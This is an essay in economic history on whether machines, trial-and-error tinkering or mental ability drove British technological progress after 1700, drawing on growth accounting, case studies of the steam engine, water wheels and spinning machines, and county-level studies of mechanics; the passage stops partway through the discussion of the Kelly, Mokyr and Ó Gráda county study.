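# Machines, Trial and Error, and Mental Ability as Causes of Technological Progress since the Eighteenth Century

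## What the question means and how it can be tested

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce from given resources. Economic historians usually track it using output per person, which is gross domestic product (GDP, the value added in producing goods and services in a year) divided by population and adjusted for inflation. For most of recorded history, output per person rose slowly and often fell back. It began a sustained rise in Britain in the eighteenth century and in much of the world in the nineteenth. Historians still disagree about why. Some emphasize the machines that replaced muscle power, others the gradual accumulation of methods found by trial and error, and others the mental ability of the people behind both. The answer also matters for forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth, because they depend on what limited growth in the past.

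### How much output per person has grown

The economic historian Stephen Broadberry (2022) estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British output per person grew by 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, or about 2.3 times in total. It then rose almost sevenfold between 1870 and 2018, so Britons produced roughly fifteen times as much per head in 2018 as in 1700. In the six centuries before 1700, English output per person grew by 0.13 per cent a year, for about the same total gain as Britain made between 1700 and 1870.

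The rate kept climbing for a long time. In Broadberry's figures it was 0.19 per cent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.44 per cent in the second half and 0.74 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth. It reached 2.4 per cent between 1950 and 1973, then dropped to 0.3 per cent after 2007. So one burst of invention around 1780 can't be the whole explanation. Whatever drove progress had to keep growing, or another cause had to replace it.

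In *The Maddison Project* (2024), the Groningen Growth and Development Centre reports that the world average rose by 1,271 per cent between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its 1820 level. Angus Maddison, the economist whose estimates the Groningen database continues, put the rise from 1700 to 1820 at about 8 per cent.

These figures are reconstructions, and the early ones are rough. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) includes a general warning from the database's compilers that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900. The world figure for 1700 is even less reliable, because Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) estimates years before 1820 by applying growth rates from Maddison's older database to a newer series. Britain's fifteenfold rise could well have been thirteenfold or seventeenfold, but it could not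 have been only twofold.

Growth must also have accelerated, even if every early estimate is off, because modern rates could not have held throughout history. In a chapter of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* for the newsletter Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford repeats a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. Projecting an income of $40,000 in the year 2000 backwards at 2 per cent a year gives an income of a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, which is too little to live on.

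Output per person is also an imperfect measure of technology, since it can overstate or understate technological progress. People in eighteenth-century Britain worked more days a year than their grandparents had, which raised output per person without any improvement in technique. But Britain's population also roughly quadrupled between 1700 and 1870, so output per person little more than doubled while total output grew about ninefold. In earlier periods, output per person had often risen as population fell, as it did after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. Crawford therefore argues that total output is the better guide to the long run, and that it shows a gradual acceleration that began long before the Industrial Revolution. That seems right about technology before 1700. Both measures have risen steeply since then, so the choice between them matters less.

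### Machines, trial and error, and four meanings of "smarter"

Mechanisation means moving a physical task from human or animal muscle and hand control to a powered machine, as when a power loom replaces a hand loom. Automation also includes mental tasks. Trial and error means improving a product or process by trying variants and keeping those that work, with or without knowing why they work. Cognitive ability means an individual's capacity to reason, learn and solve problems, as distinct from what they already know.

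Mechanisation, trial and error, and cognitive ability are different kinds of thing, although people often treat them as rival answers to one question. Mechanisation is a change in how work gets done, trial and error is a way of finding such changes, and cognitive ability is a trait of the people who find them. A single invention can involve all three, as when a clever millwright tries forty arrangements of rollers and ends up with a powered machine.

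The claim that progress came from people getting smarter is looser still. It can mean any of these:

- Higher individual ability: a person solves harder problems than before with the same schooling and the same tools.
- More training. Economists call skill and knowledge from schooling, apprenticeship or work "human capital", and speak of "upper-tail" human capital when they mean the small group of best-trained engineers, craftsmen and scientists.
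- More people thinking. Nobody is any cleverer, but ten thousand engineers now work on a problem that once occupied ten.
- Better shared knowledge and tools. An ordinary chemist with a reference library and a good balance can do what a brilliant one without them could not. The economic historian Joel Mokyr's term "useful knowledge" covers the knowledge part of this: knowledge of nature together with knowledge of how to do things.

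Strictly speaking, only higher individual ability is a change in minds. Evidence that England had unusually good mechanics in 1780 is evidence about training, and may not be evidence about ability at all. The distinction also matters for forecasts about AI, because running a thousand copies of a system resembles hiring more people, while building a system that reasons better resembles raising ability. History may contain plenty of evidence about the effect of adding people but hardly any about the effect of raising ability.

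### Trials, chances and values

A piece of bookkeeping helps to keep these apart:

useful advances per year = trials per year × chance that a trial succeeds × value of a success

We assume for now that each success has a value of one. A country whose workshops run 1,000 trials a year with a 1 per cent chance of success gets 10 useful advances. It gets 20 if either the number of trials doubles to 2,000 or the chance of success doubles to 2 per cent, so nobody could tell from the output alone which had happened.

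More people thinking means more trials. Ability, training and shared knowledge mostly raise each trial's chance of success, because a person who understands the problem skips the hopeless variants. They can also raise the value of a success by directing effort to problems worth solving. Blind trial and error means making many trials that are each unlikely to succeed. A new machine is itself a technological advance, and it can also make further trials cheaper or more accurate.

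Crawford's history of the threshing machine, which breaks the husks of wheat to free the grain, has all of this in it. The idea was in English royal documents by 1636, so conceiving of the machine was not the obstacle. When inventors tried in earnest in the 1700s, some of their machines bruised the grain and others simply broke, because threshing takes more delicacy than grinding or sawing. Working machines existed by the late 1700s, but a source from about 1800 credits a single workman named Stevenson with nearly all of those in England. In the early 1800s machine shops set up to build steam engines began making threshers with better tools and more skilled hands, and by the middle of the century railways could carry them to distant farms. Put in terms of the formula, precision tools raised the chance that a design would work, and transport raised the value of one that did. A cleverer inventor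 in 1650 would have helped with neither. (He might conceivably have invented the tools.)

Suppose that over a century the number of trials rises eightfold and the chance of success doubles. Useful advances then rise from 10 a year to 160, a gain of 150. Without the extra trials there would be only 20 advances a year, or 140 fewer. Without the better odds there would be 80, or 80 fewer. These two losses add up to 220, more than the whole gain, because the factors multiply and much of the gain depends on both rising. We therefore can't attribute a unique percentage of the gain to either factor.

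One can ask which factor changed most. In the example, trials rose by a factor of eight (three doublings) and the odds by a factor of two (one doubling), so trials made up three quarters of the change on a logarithmic scale. This is a valid description of the change, but it does not mean that three quarters of the progress would have happened anyway.

Two complications carry over to the historical evidence. First, the factors reinforce each other. Crawford describes loops in which a richer economy pays for more research, better science yields better instruments, and larger markets justify more investment. A rise in trials in one decade can therefore show up as better odds in the next. Second, small changes in average ability can matter if invention depends on a few exceptional people. As a first approximation, a factor that barely changed cannot explain a fifteenfold rise. But intelligence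 tests commonly set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and if scores follow a normal curve, a 5-point rise in the mean nearly triples the share of people above 145, which is far less than a fifteenfold rise but not negligible.

Multiplication also means that if any factor stays close to zero, raising the others does little. A related idea is that some tasks are weak links, so hard to replace that the slowest-improving ones limit total output. This idea matters a good deal for the debate over AI.

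### Proximate and ultimate causes

Maddison separated the proximate causes of growth from the ultimate ones. Proximate causes are what directly raised output: more equipment, more schooling, longer hours and better techniques. Ultimate causes explain why those things came about, and why in one place and not another. For example, a mill produced more cloth because it had a steam engine, which is a proximate explanation. The ultimate explanation is that someone devised the engine and had the means and the reason to do so. Crediting machines and crediting minds often don't conflict, because they answer different questions.

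Economists study proximate causes with growth accounting, which attributes output to measured inputs (labour and capital, sometimes also schooling and land) and to the efficiency with which people combine them, called total factor productivity (TFP). They calculate TFP growth by subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by its share in costs, from output growth. This remainder includes measurement errors as well as the effects of new techniques, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

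In the simplest version, per head, the equation is:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + growth of TFP

If output per head grows by 2 per cent, capital per head grows by 3 per cent, and capital's share is 0.3, then capital contributes 0.9 percentage points of the growth in output per head and total factor productivity (TFP) contributes the other 1.1.

Broadberry breaks down the growth of output per head in Britain from the 1690s to the 1830s, the period that contains the classic inventions. Output per head grew by 0.34 per cent a year. Extra working days contributed 0.08 percentage points, capital 0.04 and schooling 0.02, while falling land per person subtracted 0.10. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.31 points, about nine tenths of the total.

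It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that neither machines nor minds did much, because TFP is a remainder that combines the causes this debate most needs to separate. If a manufacturer replaces an old machine with a better one at the same price, the measured stock of capital does not change and the gain goes into TFP. Gains from a clever rearrangement of the workshop, or from an improvement somebody found by accident, go there too. The schooling figure is based on average years of education, which would hardly register a few thousand superb instrument makers, so most of their contribution also ends up in TFP.

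In Britain, output per hour grew by 1.06 per cent a year between 1873 and 1913. TFP accounts for only 0.10 points of that, and better-schooled labour and more capital account for the rest. Few historians would say that invention nearly stopped in those decades. New techniques arrived in new equipment, which the accounts record as capital rather than TFP.

Broadberry sets out two leading explanations of the ultimate causes of Britain industrialising first, neither of which requires the British to have been born cleverer than the French. Robert Allen argues that because British wages were high and British coal was cheap, it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal, though for some time it was not profitable to use them elsewhere. Mokyr argues that an "Industrial Enlightenment" connected scientists and engineers, who sought practical results by experiment, with a large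 supply of skilled craftsmen. Allen and Mokyr see their explanations as rivals, but Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, thinks they are compatible. Broadberry agrees that inventors could respond to prices within a culture that helped them to do so. In terms of the formula, high wages raised the value of a successful labour-saving invention, while shared knowledge and craft skill raised the chance of success.

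### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about who the inventors were, where industry started, and what progress tracked over time.

| If the main driver was | Inventors should mostly be | Industry should start where | Progress should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisation | People close to costly hand work | Labour is dear and fuel is cheap | Powered equipment per worker |
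| Trial and error | Practising makers, often unable to explain why a design works | Many workshops already make the product | The number of trials and the amount produced |
| Individual ability | Exceptionally able people, even among those with equal training | Ability is high after allowing for schooling | Measured ability, especially at the top |
| Training | Pupils of good masters, later of good engineering schools | Skilled mechanics are plentiful | The stock of upper-tail human capital |
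| More people thinking | No special type | Populations are large and well connected | The head count of people working on problems |
| Shared knowledge and tools | Readers, letter-writers and members of learned societies | Books, instruments and experts are within reach | Access to useful knowledge |

Nobody gave intelligence tests to eighteenth-century inventors, so ability in that period has to be inferred from indirect signs, most of which also reflect education and family money. Regional comparisons are also difficult, because the proposed causes can occur together. A coalfield with high wages would attract mechanics, and a district full of mechanics would run more trials, so a map of early industry could fit four rows of the table at once. The most useful cases are those where one proposed cause was present without another, such as a region with coal but few craftsmen, or well-schooled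 people with no machinery to improve.

Comparisons are clearer in the twentieth century, because average test scores (the Flynn effect) and the number of researchers both rose, but at different rates. If the number of researchers multiplies and the yearly flow of advances does not, then either the chance of success or the value of each success has fallen.

Any test that relies on dates also has to allow for the delay between an invention and its economic effects. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Crafts's finding that the productivity gains from steam came only after 1830, decades after the engine had entered British industry, because the sectors that first used it were a small part of the economy. A historian who compared inventions only with output in the same decade would conclude that steam had little effect.

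## How eighteenth-century inventions were made

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith credited improvements in machinery to three groups. Workmen who repeated one simple operation all day looked for easier ways of doing it. Machine makers found improvements once building machines had become a trade of its own. The third group, "philosophers or men of speculation", observed everything rather than making anything, and so could combine ideas from distant fields. This last group included the people we would now call scientists.

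Smith's best-known example of a workman's invention is about a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. He wanted to play, so he tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, which then worked the valve for him. Historians doubt that this happened. In his lectures of 1762–63, Smith had given more weight to philosophers. Mokyr (2017), in *Bottom-up or top-down?*, quotes him as saying that a very few people supply the thought and reason of the multitudes who labour. Mokyr finds the remark striking for its date, because natural philosophy (roughly, what became physics and chemistry) had directly produced few technologies by then.

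Steam engines, water wheels and spinning machines are useful cases for comparing these views because inventors had a sound principle for the steam engine, a mistaken theory of the water wheel and no theory of spinning.

### The steam engine from Newcomen to Watt

By the late seventeenth century, experimenters had established that the atmosphere has weight and presses on everything with a force of about 15 pounds per square inch. If someone could empty the space under a piston, the atmosphere would push the piston down, with a force of about three tons if it was two feet across.

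In *Thoughts On The Industrial Revolution*, the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone traces the steps from this principle to a working engine. Denis Papin, a French experimenter who worked with Robert Boyle at the Royal Society in London, saw that steam could do the emptying, since it leaves a near vacuum when it condenses into water. His design for a piston engine was unsuccessful. Thomas Savery took up the idea and built a steam pump that worked moderately well. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, installed his first working engine.

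In Newcomen's engine, steam from a boiler filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water inside the cylinder condensed the steam, the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam lifted the pump rods at its other end. It is uncertain how much Newcomen knew of Papin's work. He may have discovered the jet by luck. Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who worked on the engines in England soon afterwards, wrote that Newcomen had been cooling the cylinder from the outside until some water leaked in through a flaw in the metal. By Triewald's account, the steam condensed so suddenly that the piston broke its chain and crushed the bottom of the cylinder. The theory of air pressure did not explain how to seal a piston, how large to make a boiler or when to open a valve, so Newcomen had to find these things out by building.

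James Watt's improvement to the steam engine began in the winter of 1763–64, when he was an instrument maker for the University of Glasgow and was repairing its model of a Newcomen engine. The model ran out of steam after a few strokes. Watt measured its steam use and found that each stroke took several times the volume of the cylinder. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, so much of the steam for the next stroke went into reheating it. The cylinder had to be hot to save steam but cold to condense it. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

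James Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, but the first commercial engines did not start work until 1776, partly because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a better boring machine. In *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2014) lists Wilkinson among the leading inventors from modest, artisanal backgrounds. He adds that until 1795 Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, relied heavily on outside manufacturers and engine erectors, who depended on skilled artisans with no training in science or mathematics.

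Historians have argued for two centuries over what Watt owed to Joseph Black, the Glasgow chemist who discovered latent heat. Black had found that water at boiling point absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns to steam, without getting any hotter. The amount is more than five times what it takes to bring the same water from freezing to boiling. Goldstone writes that Watt used insights from this theory to redesign the engine, a claim that goes back to John Robison, a friend of both men. Watt denied it in old age. He said he had noticed for himself that a little steam could heat a surprising amount of water, and that Black then explained why. He said the theory had not suggested the condenser, though Black's knowledge and his way of reasoning and experimenting had helped a great deal.

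The physics supports Watt's account of his invention. Steam gives up the same latent heat wherever it condenses, so a separate condenser saves none of the latent heat in the steam that drives the piston. It saves heat because the cylinder does not have to be reheated. Watt could work this out with only careful measurements and the knowledge that cold metal condenses steam. Black's theory probably helped him understand his results without giving him the design. His debt to Black's methods is harder to dismiss, because he found the engine's fault by measuring the steam.

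### Smeaton's water wheels

According to estimates that Ó Gráda reproduces, water supplied 70,000 horsepower in Britain in 1760 and steam only 5,000, and steam did not catch up until around 1830. Goldstone points out that the efficiency and output of water wheels rose far more between 1730 and 1830 than in the previous seven centuries, and he gives much of the credit to John Smeaton's experiments.

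Smeaton had trained as a maker of mathematical instruments, according to the Mills Archive's *John Smeaton F.R.S (1724-1792)* (2022). He made most of his experiments in 1752 and 1753, on a model wheel about two feet across. He compared the two main types of wheel. A stream pushes against the paddles at the bottom of an undershot wheel, while an overshot wheel has buckets that fill at the top and descend under the weight of the water.

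Smeaton, in *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind*, which he read to the Royal Society in 1759, began by defining power as a weight multiplied by the height to which it can be raised in a given time. This let him compare what went into a wheel with what came out:

efficiency = (weight lifted × height it rises per minute) ÷ (weight of water used per minute × height it effectively falls)

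The effective fall is the drop that would give the water the speed it has when it strikes the wheel. To find that speed despite friction, Smeaton hung a small weight on the axle to help turn the wheel, and adjusted it until the wheel turned equally fast with the water running and without it. The weight then exactly cancelled the friction, so the rim must have been moving as fast as the water.

He next made the wheel lift weights. In one set of trials, it made 45 turns a minute with a load of 4 pounds, so weight times turns came to 180. With 8 pounds it made 30 turns, for a product of 240. With 11 pounds the product fell to 181½, and at 12 pounds the wheel stopped. The best load was therefore 8 pounds. At that load, 264.7 pounds of water a minute with an effective fall of 15 inches gave a power of 3,970. The wheel lifted 9.375 pounds (including an allowance for friction) through 135 inches,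 which gave an effect of 1,266 and an efficiency of 32 per cent.

Smeaton tried to change one thing at a time. He held the sluice gate at a fixed opening with a peg while he lowered the water level in steps from 33 inches to 6, searching for the best load at every level. Then he moved the peg to the next hole and repeated the tests. But lowering the level reduced both the speed of the water and the quantity flowing. To separate their effects, he compared runs from different parts of his table. Two runs had the same effective fall of 7.29 inches, but one used 161 pounds of water a minute and the other 355. If output rose in proportion to the quantity of water, the first run's output of 328 should have risen to 723 in the second, but he measured 785. Four other pairs agreed more closely, and he concluded that output was very nearly proportional to the quantity of water.

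The undershot wheel returned about 30 per cent of the water's power across 27 sets of trials, and Smeaton thought a third was a fair figure for large wheels. The overshot wheel returned between 52 and 76 per cent, and about two thirds on average. Smeaton wrote that anyone reasoning without experiment might expect the two to perform equally, because the same water falls the same distance. He thought the wheels differed because water loses part of its power when it strikes a paddle and splashes out of shape, but not when it rests in a bucket. He therefore advised making an overshot wheel as high as the site allowed, to minimise the water's impact.

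The existing mathematical theory of the undershot wheel was wrong. The French mathematician Antoine Parent had used the newly invented calculus to work out that the wheel did best at a third of the speed of the water, where it would receive four ninths of the full force. Multiplying the two gives 4/27, so in theory no such wheel could capture more than about 15 per cent of the power. Smeaton got twice that. He pointed out that the theory assumed an open river, where water can escape around the paddles, whereas his wheel ran in a channel that prevented this. After writing this, he discovered that the mathematician Leonhard Euler had stated in 1748 that the force in such a case was nearly double, but had neither proved it nor used it. Mokyr adds that Daniel Bernoulli had noticed errors in Parent's work in the 1730s, and that correcting the theory took many more decades.

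Smeaton also found that the theorists were wrong about windmills. The sail angle that Parent and later geometers had calculated to be the best did the least work of any he tested, scoring 318 on his measure. Flat sails at the angle millwrights commonly used scored about 460, and sails of the same area with a twist along their length, as on Dutch mills, scored 639. Millwrights had evidently found these better designs by trial and error over generations.

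Smeaton's experiments gave him rules relating output to fall, flow and speed, which he could apply to a mill he had never seen, whereas a millwright who tries a new wheel learns only whether that wheel is better. He held back the results from his model for six years until he had tested them on full-sized mills, because a design may do well as a model and fail when built large. The Mills Archive counts 54 watermills among his designs. He also kept up with theory, and *An Experimental Examination of the Quantity and Proportion of Mechanic Power*, which he published in 1776, opens with Isaac Newton's definition of the quantity of motion.

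### The spinning machines

Spinning means drawing out loose fibres and twisting them into thread. A hand spinner drew the fibres with her fingers and made one thread at a time. Natural philosophers had no theory of how fibres slide and grip, so the people who mechanised spinning had to rely on imitation and trial and error.

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, copied a spinner's movements but spun several threads at once. The operator turned a wheel with one hand to drive a row of spindles, at first eight, and with the other pulled back a bar that gripped all the threads and drew them out together. Mokyr describes the jenny as the first machine that definitely replaced human fingers in spinning.

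Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew out the fibres with rollers. The strand passed between one pair of rollers and then another turning faster. If the second pair turns five times as fast as the first, the strand comes out five times as long and a fifth as thick. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt had patented roller spinning in 1738 but never made it profitable. Much of the difficulty was in spacing the rollers. Pairs set too close together grip the same fibre and snap it, while pairs set too far apart let the fibres drift and make the thread lumpy. The right distance depends on the length of the cotton fibres. A builder could find it, and the right weight for pressing the rollers together, only by trial and error.

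Goldstone objects to calling Arkwright a tinkerer. Arkwright was a wig-maker who met many people working on textile machinery on his travels. He hired several craftsmen, including the clockmaker John Kay (not the inventor of the flying shuttle), who got the water frame working, and then raised the money to put it into production. Goldstone is right that Arkwright was no lone genius, but hiring craftsmen to run trials is still trial and error, though better organised. Ó Gráda notes that when Arkwright and his partner Jedediah Strutt were staffing their mill at Cromford in 1771, they advertised for clockmakers who understood gears, a smith who could forge and file, and wood turners.

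Samuel Crompton's mule, finished in 1779, combined Arkwright's rollers with a moving carriage like the jenny's. The rollers did part of the drawing and the carriage did the rest more gently, which made a finer, stronger thread. Crompton had worked at the loom and the jenny himself, and according to an early memoir that Ó Gráda quotes, he had only the tools he could buy with his small earnings from that work. Of the inventors in these cases, he is the closest to Smith's inventive workman. These machines multiplied the amount of yarn one person could spin, and natural philosophy contributed almost nothing to their invention.

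### The dispute over science

The historian Margaret Jacob thinks economic historians have paid too much attention to Arkwright and too little to Watt. In *The First Knowledge Economy* (2014) she argues that Britain industrialised first mainly because its entrepreneurs and engineers were more familiar with science than their rivals abroad. The British learned Newtonian mechanics from textbooks and travelling lecturers, and they met men of science at clubs such as the Lunar Society in Birmingham.

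However, the historian David Wootton writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr’s economy of ideas* that most historians of science think key technologies such as the steam engine came from tinkering. They think science in the modern sense arrived only in the nineteenth century, too late to have caused industrialisation. Wootton disagrees with them. The tinkering view has some support from the economic historian Zorina Khan, who studied the backgrounds of Britain's major inventors from 1750 to 1930. She found that scientists and trained engineers were poorly represented among them, and that the inventors did not specialise much until late in the nineteenth century.

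Ó Gráda's review of Jacob's book is the most useful assessment of the evidence. His main complaint is that Jacob's examples are unrepresentative. Jacob gives three chapters to Boulton and Watt, a pair of Manchester cotton spinners and a Leeds linen manufacturer, all of them keen on both science and steam. However, of about eighty famous inventors in a list compiled by Robert Allen, around half had some connection with Enlightenment science. Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied 759 lesser-known improvers and found that fewer than a quarter had any schooling beyond an apprenticeship, and only one in seven belonged to a learned society.

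The figures also vary by industry. Before 1800, only 2 of the 124 textile improvers joined the Royal Society, compared with 31 of the 73 instrument makers. Mokyr sensibly warns from this contrast against generalising about the Industrial Revolution from cotton, and it is equally unwise to generalise from Watt.

Membership of a learned society is weak evidence in any case. The Lunar Society had about a dozen members, who rarely met and did not admit even the most gifted of Boulton and Watt's employees. Manufacturers often joined such clubs for social standing. Boulton and Watt were so secretive that the agricultural writer Arthur Young complained he could learn nothing in Birmingham. Ó Gráda suspects that industrial spies spread more useful knowledge than the learned societies did.

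Ó Gráda finds plenty of invention that needed no natural philosophy. The Leeds engineer Matthew Murray, a rival of Boulton and Watt, did his calculations with a carpenter's slide rule. A group of provincial surgeons and apothecaries without formal medical training improved smallpox inoculation, though many academically trained physicians opposed them. Productivity in watchmaking rose throughout the eighteenth century with hardly any major inventions. Ó Gráda concludes that between the 1760s and the 1830s the human capital that mattered was mainly the skill, dexterity and occasional genius of craftsmen. He finds Jacob's claims about science plausible for the later nineteenth century.

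I find Ó Gráda persuasive about textbooks and clubs, but part of the disagreement is over what the word "science" covers. Goldstone agrees that continental theory did little for industry. He thinks Britain differed in its habit of settling questions by public experiment with instruments, which spread from the Royal Society to lecturers, mechanics and craftsmen. Smeaton fits that description perfectly, Watt fits it well, and Crompton does not seem to fit it at all. Goldstone also counts the power loom, the potteries and several other advances as products of experimental programmes, but that term can cover almost any series of trials, and then it no longer separates science from tinkering.

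Little of the evidence here isolates mental ability. Henry Cort devised a better way of turning pig iron into wrought iron. Black called him "a plain Englishman, without Science" and attributed his success to natural ingenuity and an aptitude for experiment. This is contemporary testimony to Cort's ability, as distinct from schooling, but it does not show that clever people had become more common.

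### Whether tinkering runs out

Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining what sustained technological growth requires, argues that artisans could not have kept technology advancing indefinitely without new ideas about nature. He divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is about nature (such as the fact that the atmosphere has weight), and prescriptive knowledge, which is about how to do things and which he compares to a recipe. A person can follow a recipe, and even improve it, without knowing why it works. But without new propositional knowledge, Mokyr says, artisans' improvements would have run into diminishing returns and progress would eventually have stopped, as he thinks it did in the Middle East and South Asia despite their excellent craftsmen.

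A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose a millwright tries designs at random from a fixed range and keeps the best so far. The second design has a one in two chance of being the best yet, the third one in three, and the hundredth one in a hundred. If the first design counts as an improvement, he can expect about three improvements in the first 10 trials, just over two in the next 90, and just over two in the next 900. Each improvement takes far more trials than the last. Learning something new about nature can give him a different range of designs to try, which raises his chances again.

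Real craftsmen do better than the model suggests because they vary the best design so far, which shifts the range of designs they try. Watchmaking seems to have improved in this way for a century. The model therefore shows how tinkering can stop producing improvements, but not how soon.

The steam engine supports Mokyr most clearly. Goldstone says miners had reached 300 feet by 1700 with the best horse-driven pumps, and 600 feet by 1765 with Newcomen's engine. People could have improved horse pumps indefinitely without arriving at an engine driven by the weight of the air, because nobody would think to try one without knowing that air has weight. After that, much progress was possible without further theory. Watt needed little theory for the condenser, and Cornish engineers later improved the engine for decades mostly through practice.

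Water wheels also support Mokyr's claim, since craft brought slow gains over seven centuries and Smeaton then brought fast ones. But the accepted theory was false and would have misled anyone who relied on it, and Smeaton's contribution was a set of measured regularities. Mokyr can fairly call these propositional knowledge, since they describe how water behaves, but a definition that wide makes his claim hard to refute. Goldstone similarly objects to the whole idea of useful knowledge. He says we identify which knowledge was useful by looking at what industry later used, so it is nearly circular to say that useful knowledge caused industry to grow. He prefers to name the knowledge that mattered, which he takes to be mechanics and chemistry.

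Spinning is a difficult case for Mokyr's argument. Three major inventions came out of workshops in about fifteen years, with no sign of diminishing returns, and they required no propositional knowledge beyond what any spinner or clockmaker had. Mokyr could reply that fifteen years is too short a test, and that cotton soon needed chemistry. Charles Tennant's bleaching powder of 1799, for example, replaced much slower ways of whitening cloth. Ó Gráda counts it as a product of trial and error that any observant artisan might have found, but Tennant made it with chlorine, so no artisan could have found it before the chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele first isolated that gas in 1774.

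So Mokyr is probably right that craft alone would have slowed down eventually, though these cases don't show when. The evidence that science was enough by itself is much weaker. France was still ahead of Britain in applied science around 1800. Denis Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, which described the trades in detail, had sold 25,000 copies by 1789, about half of them to French readers. Ó Gráda thinks France lacked Britain's abundance of mechanics and artisan-entrepreneurs. Mokyr also regards highly skilled artisans as indispensable, because instructions always leave out something that someone in the workshop has to know how to supply.

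## Skill, schooling and mental ability in the first industrial regions, 1750–1850

If written instructions always leave out some knowledge that workshops must supply, as Mokyr holds, industry should have grown fastest where good workshops already existed. Economic historians have tested this prediction for England and France using census occupations, apprenticeship fees, wages and book subscriptions, none of which directly measures cognitive ability.

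### How 759 mechanics learned their trades

Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, argue that Britain's advantage came more from the people who made inventions work than from its famous inventors. They distinguish "tweakers", who improved and adapted existing inventions, from "implementers", who could build, install and repair complicated equipment without inventing anything. They place both groups in the most skilled 3 to 5 per cent of the workforce.

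Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample consists of 758 men and one woman, Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. All were born between 1660 and 1830. The two researchers found them in biographical dictionaries, histories of particular industries and online lists of engineers. They included only people who had made some improvement, however small, and left out those whose role was purely commercial.

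About 450 of the 759 left some record of their training. Two thirds of these had served an apprenticeship and a quarter had attended university (a few had done both). If none of the rest had served an apprenticeship, the share of apprentices among all 759 would be 40 per cent. Records are scarcest in textiles, where four in five left no record of any training.

In an apprenticeship, a family paid a master to take a boy, usually at about fourteen, and teach him the trade while he worked. By then English guilds were too weak to limit the number of apprentices. Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite Karine van der Beek's finding that the number of apprentices in machine building and precision instruments rose between 1710 and 1772, mostly in the industrialising Midlands, while relative fees in highly skilled trades did not rise over the long run. If places had been scarce, masters could have charged more.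 Parliament repealed the law requiring apprenticeships in 1814, yet about two thirds of the men born after 1800 whose training is known still served an apprenticeship. Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the chief source of technical human capital in this period.

Forty per cent of the sample never took out a patent. The share was 65 per cent among instrument makers and 19 per cent in textiles, so a historian who counted only patents would miss much of the instrument makers' work.

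This evidence describes how successful improvers trained, but it can't show that training made them successful, because the sample includes no one who failed and no one from France. Meisenzahl and Mokyr warn that the people who left records may not be typical. Masters may also have preferred clever boys, in which case a good apprenticeship was partly a sign of ability.

### Mechanics and textile mills in 41 English counties

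Researchers can learn more by comparing places, because the comparison includes places where industry failed to grow. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tried to explain why some of England's 41 counties had far more men working in textiles in 1831 than others. They argue that as roads, rivers and canals improved, counties with bad farmland and low wages could buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing. Some of that manufacturing, such as clockmaking and iron founding, required skill. Craftsmen there earned more and could pay for better training for their sons, so the next generation was ready to build machines when inventors needed them.

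Kelly and colleagues measured wages by the pay of farm labourers in the 1760s. Skill was harder to measure, because no census recorded occupations in the eighteenth century. From the 1851 census, they calculated what share of the men in their sixties born in each county were mechanics or toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships around the late 1790s.

The results are given as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. The elasticity of textile employment with respect to skill was about 2, so a county with twice the share of mechanics had roughly four times the share of men in textiles, other things being equal. For wages it was about −6, so a county with wages 10 per cent higher had a textile share about 44 per cent lower. Skill, wages, access to markets and a control for latitude together account for 70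 per cent of the variation between counties. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics. It failed to mechanise, and West Yorkshire, which had many mechanics, took over the industry.

Literacy, the number of banks, water power and distance from coal added almost nothing. Skill also did not predict where people made shoes or clothes. Those trades had barely mechanised, so this is what one would expect if mechanics mattered because of machines. Heavy metalworking grew up near coal, especially in the West Midlands, where people had worked metal for centuries, and the number of mechanics made no difference.

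Kelly and colleagues did not find an effect of literacy, but their evidence is too weak to rule one out. The literacy figures come from convicts, and with only 41 counties the margin of error is so wide that the true elasticity could be as large as the one for skill.

The growth of the mills may also have produced the mechanics, rather than the reverse. A boy apprenticed to a Lancashire blacksmith in 1797 might have become a machine builder because mills opened nearby, and the 1851 census would list him as a mechanic. The counts of watchmakers, locksmiths and gunsmiths, whose trades were older than the mills, were weak predictors of textile employment. Kelly and colleagues think this is because men with those skills, or their pupils, had moved into toolmaking by 1851. That is plausible, but we would expect the same result if the mills had created the mechanics.

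To deal with this, they used the fee for a watchmaking apprenticeship between 1750 and 1780 as an instrument, which they hope is linked to later textile employment only through the supply of skill. Fees were lower where many masters competed for apprentices. The elasticity rises from 2.1 to 3.2 when it is estimated only from the differences in skill that go with these fees, though with a much larger margin of error.

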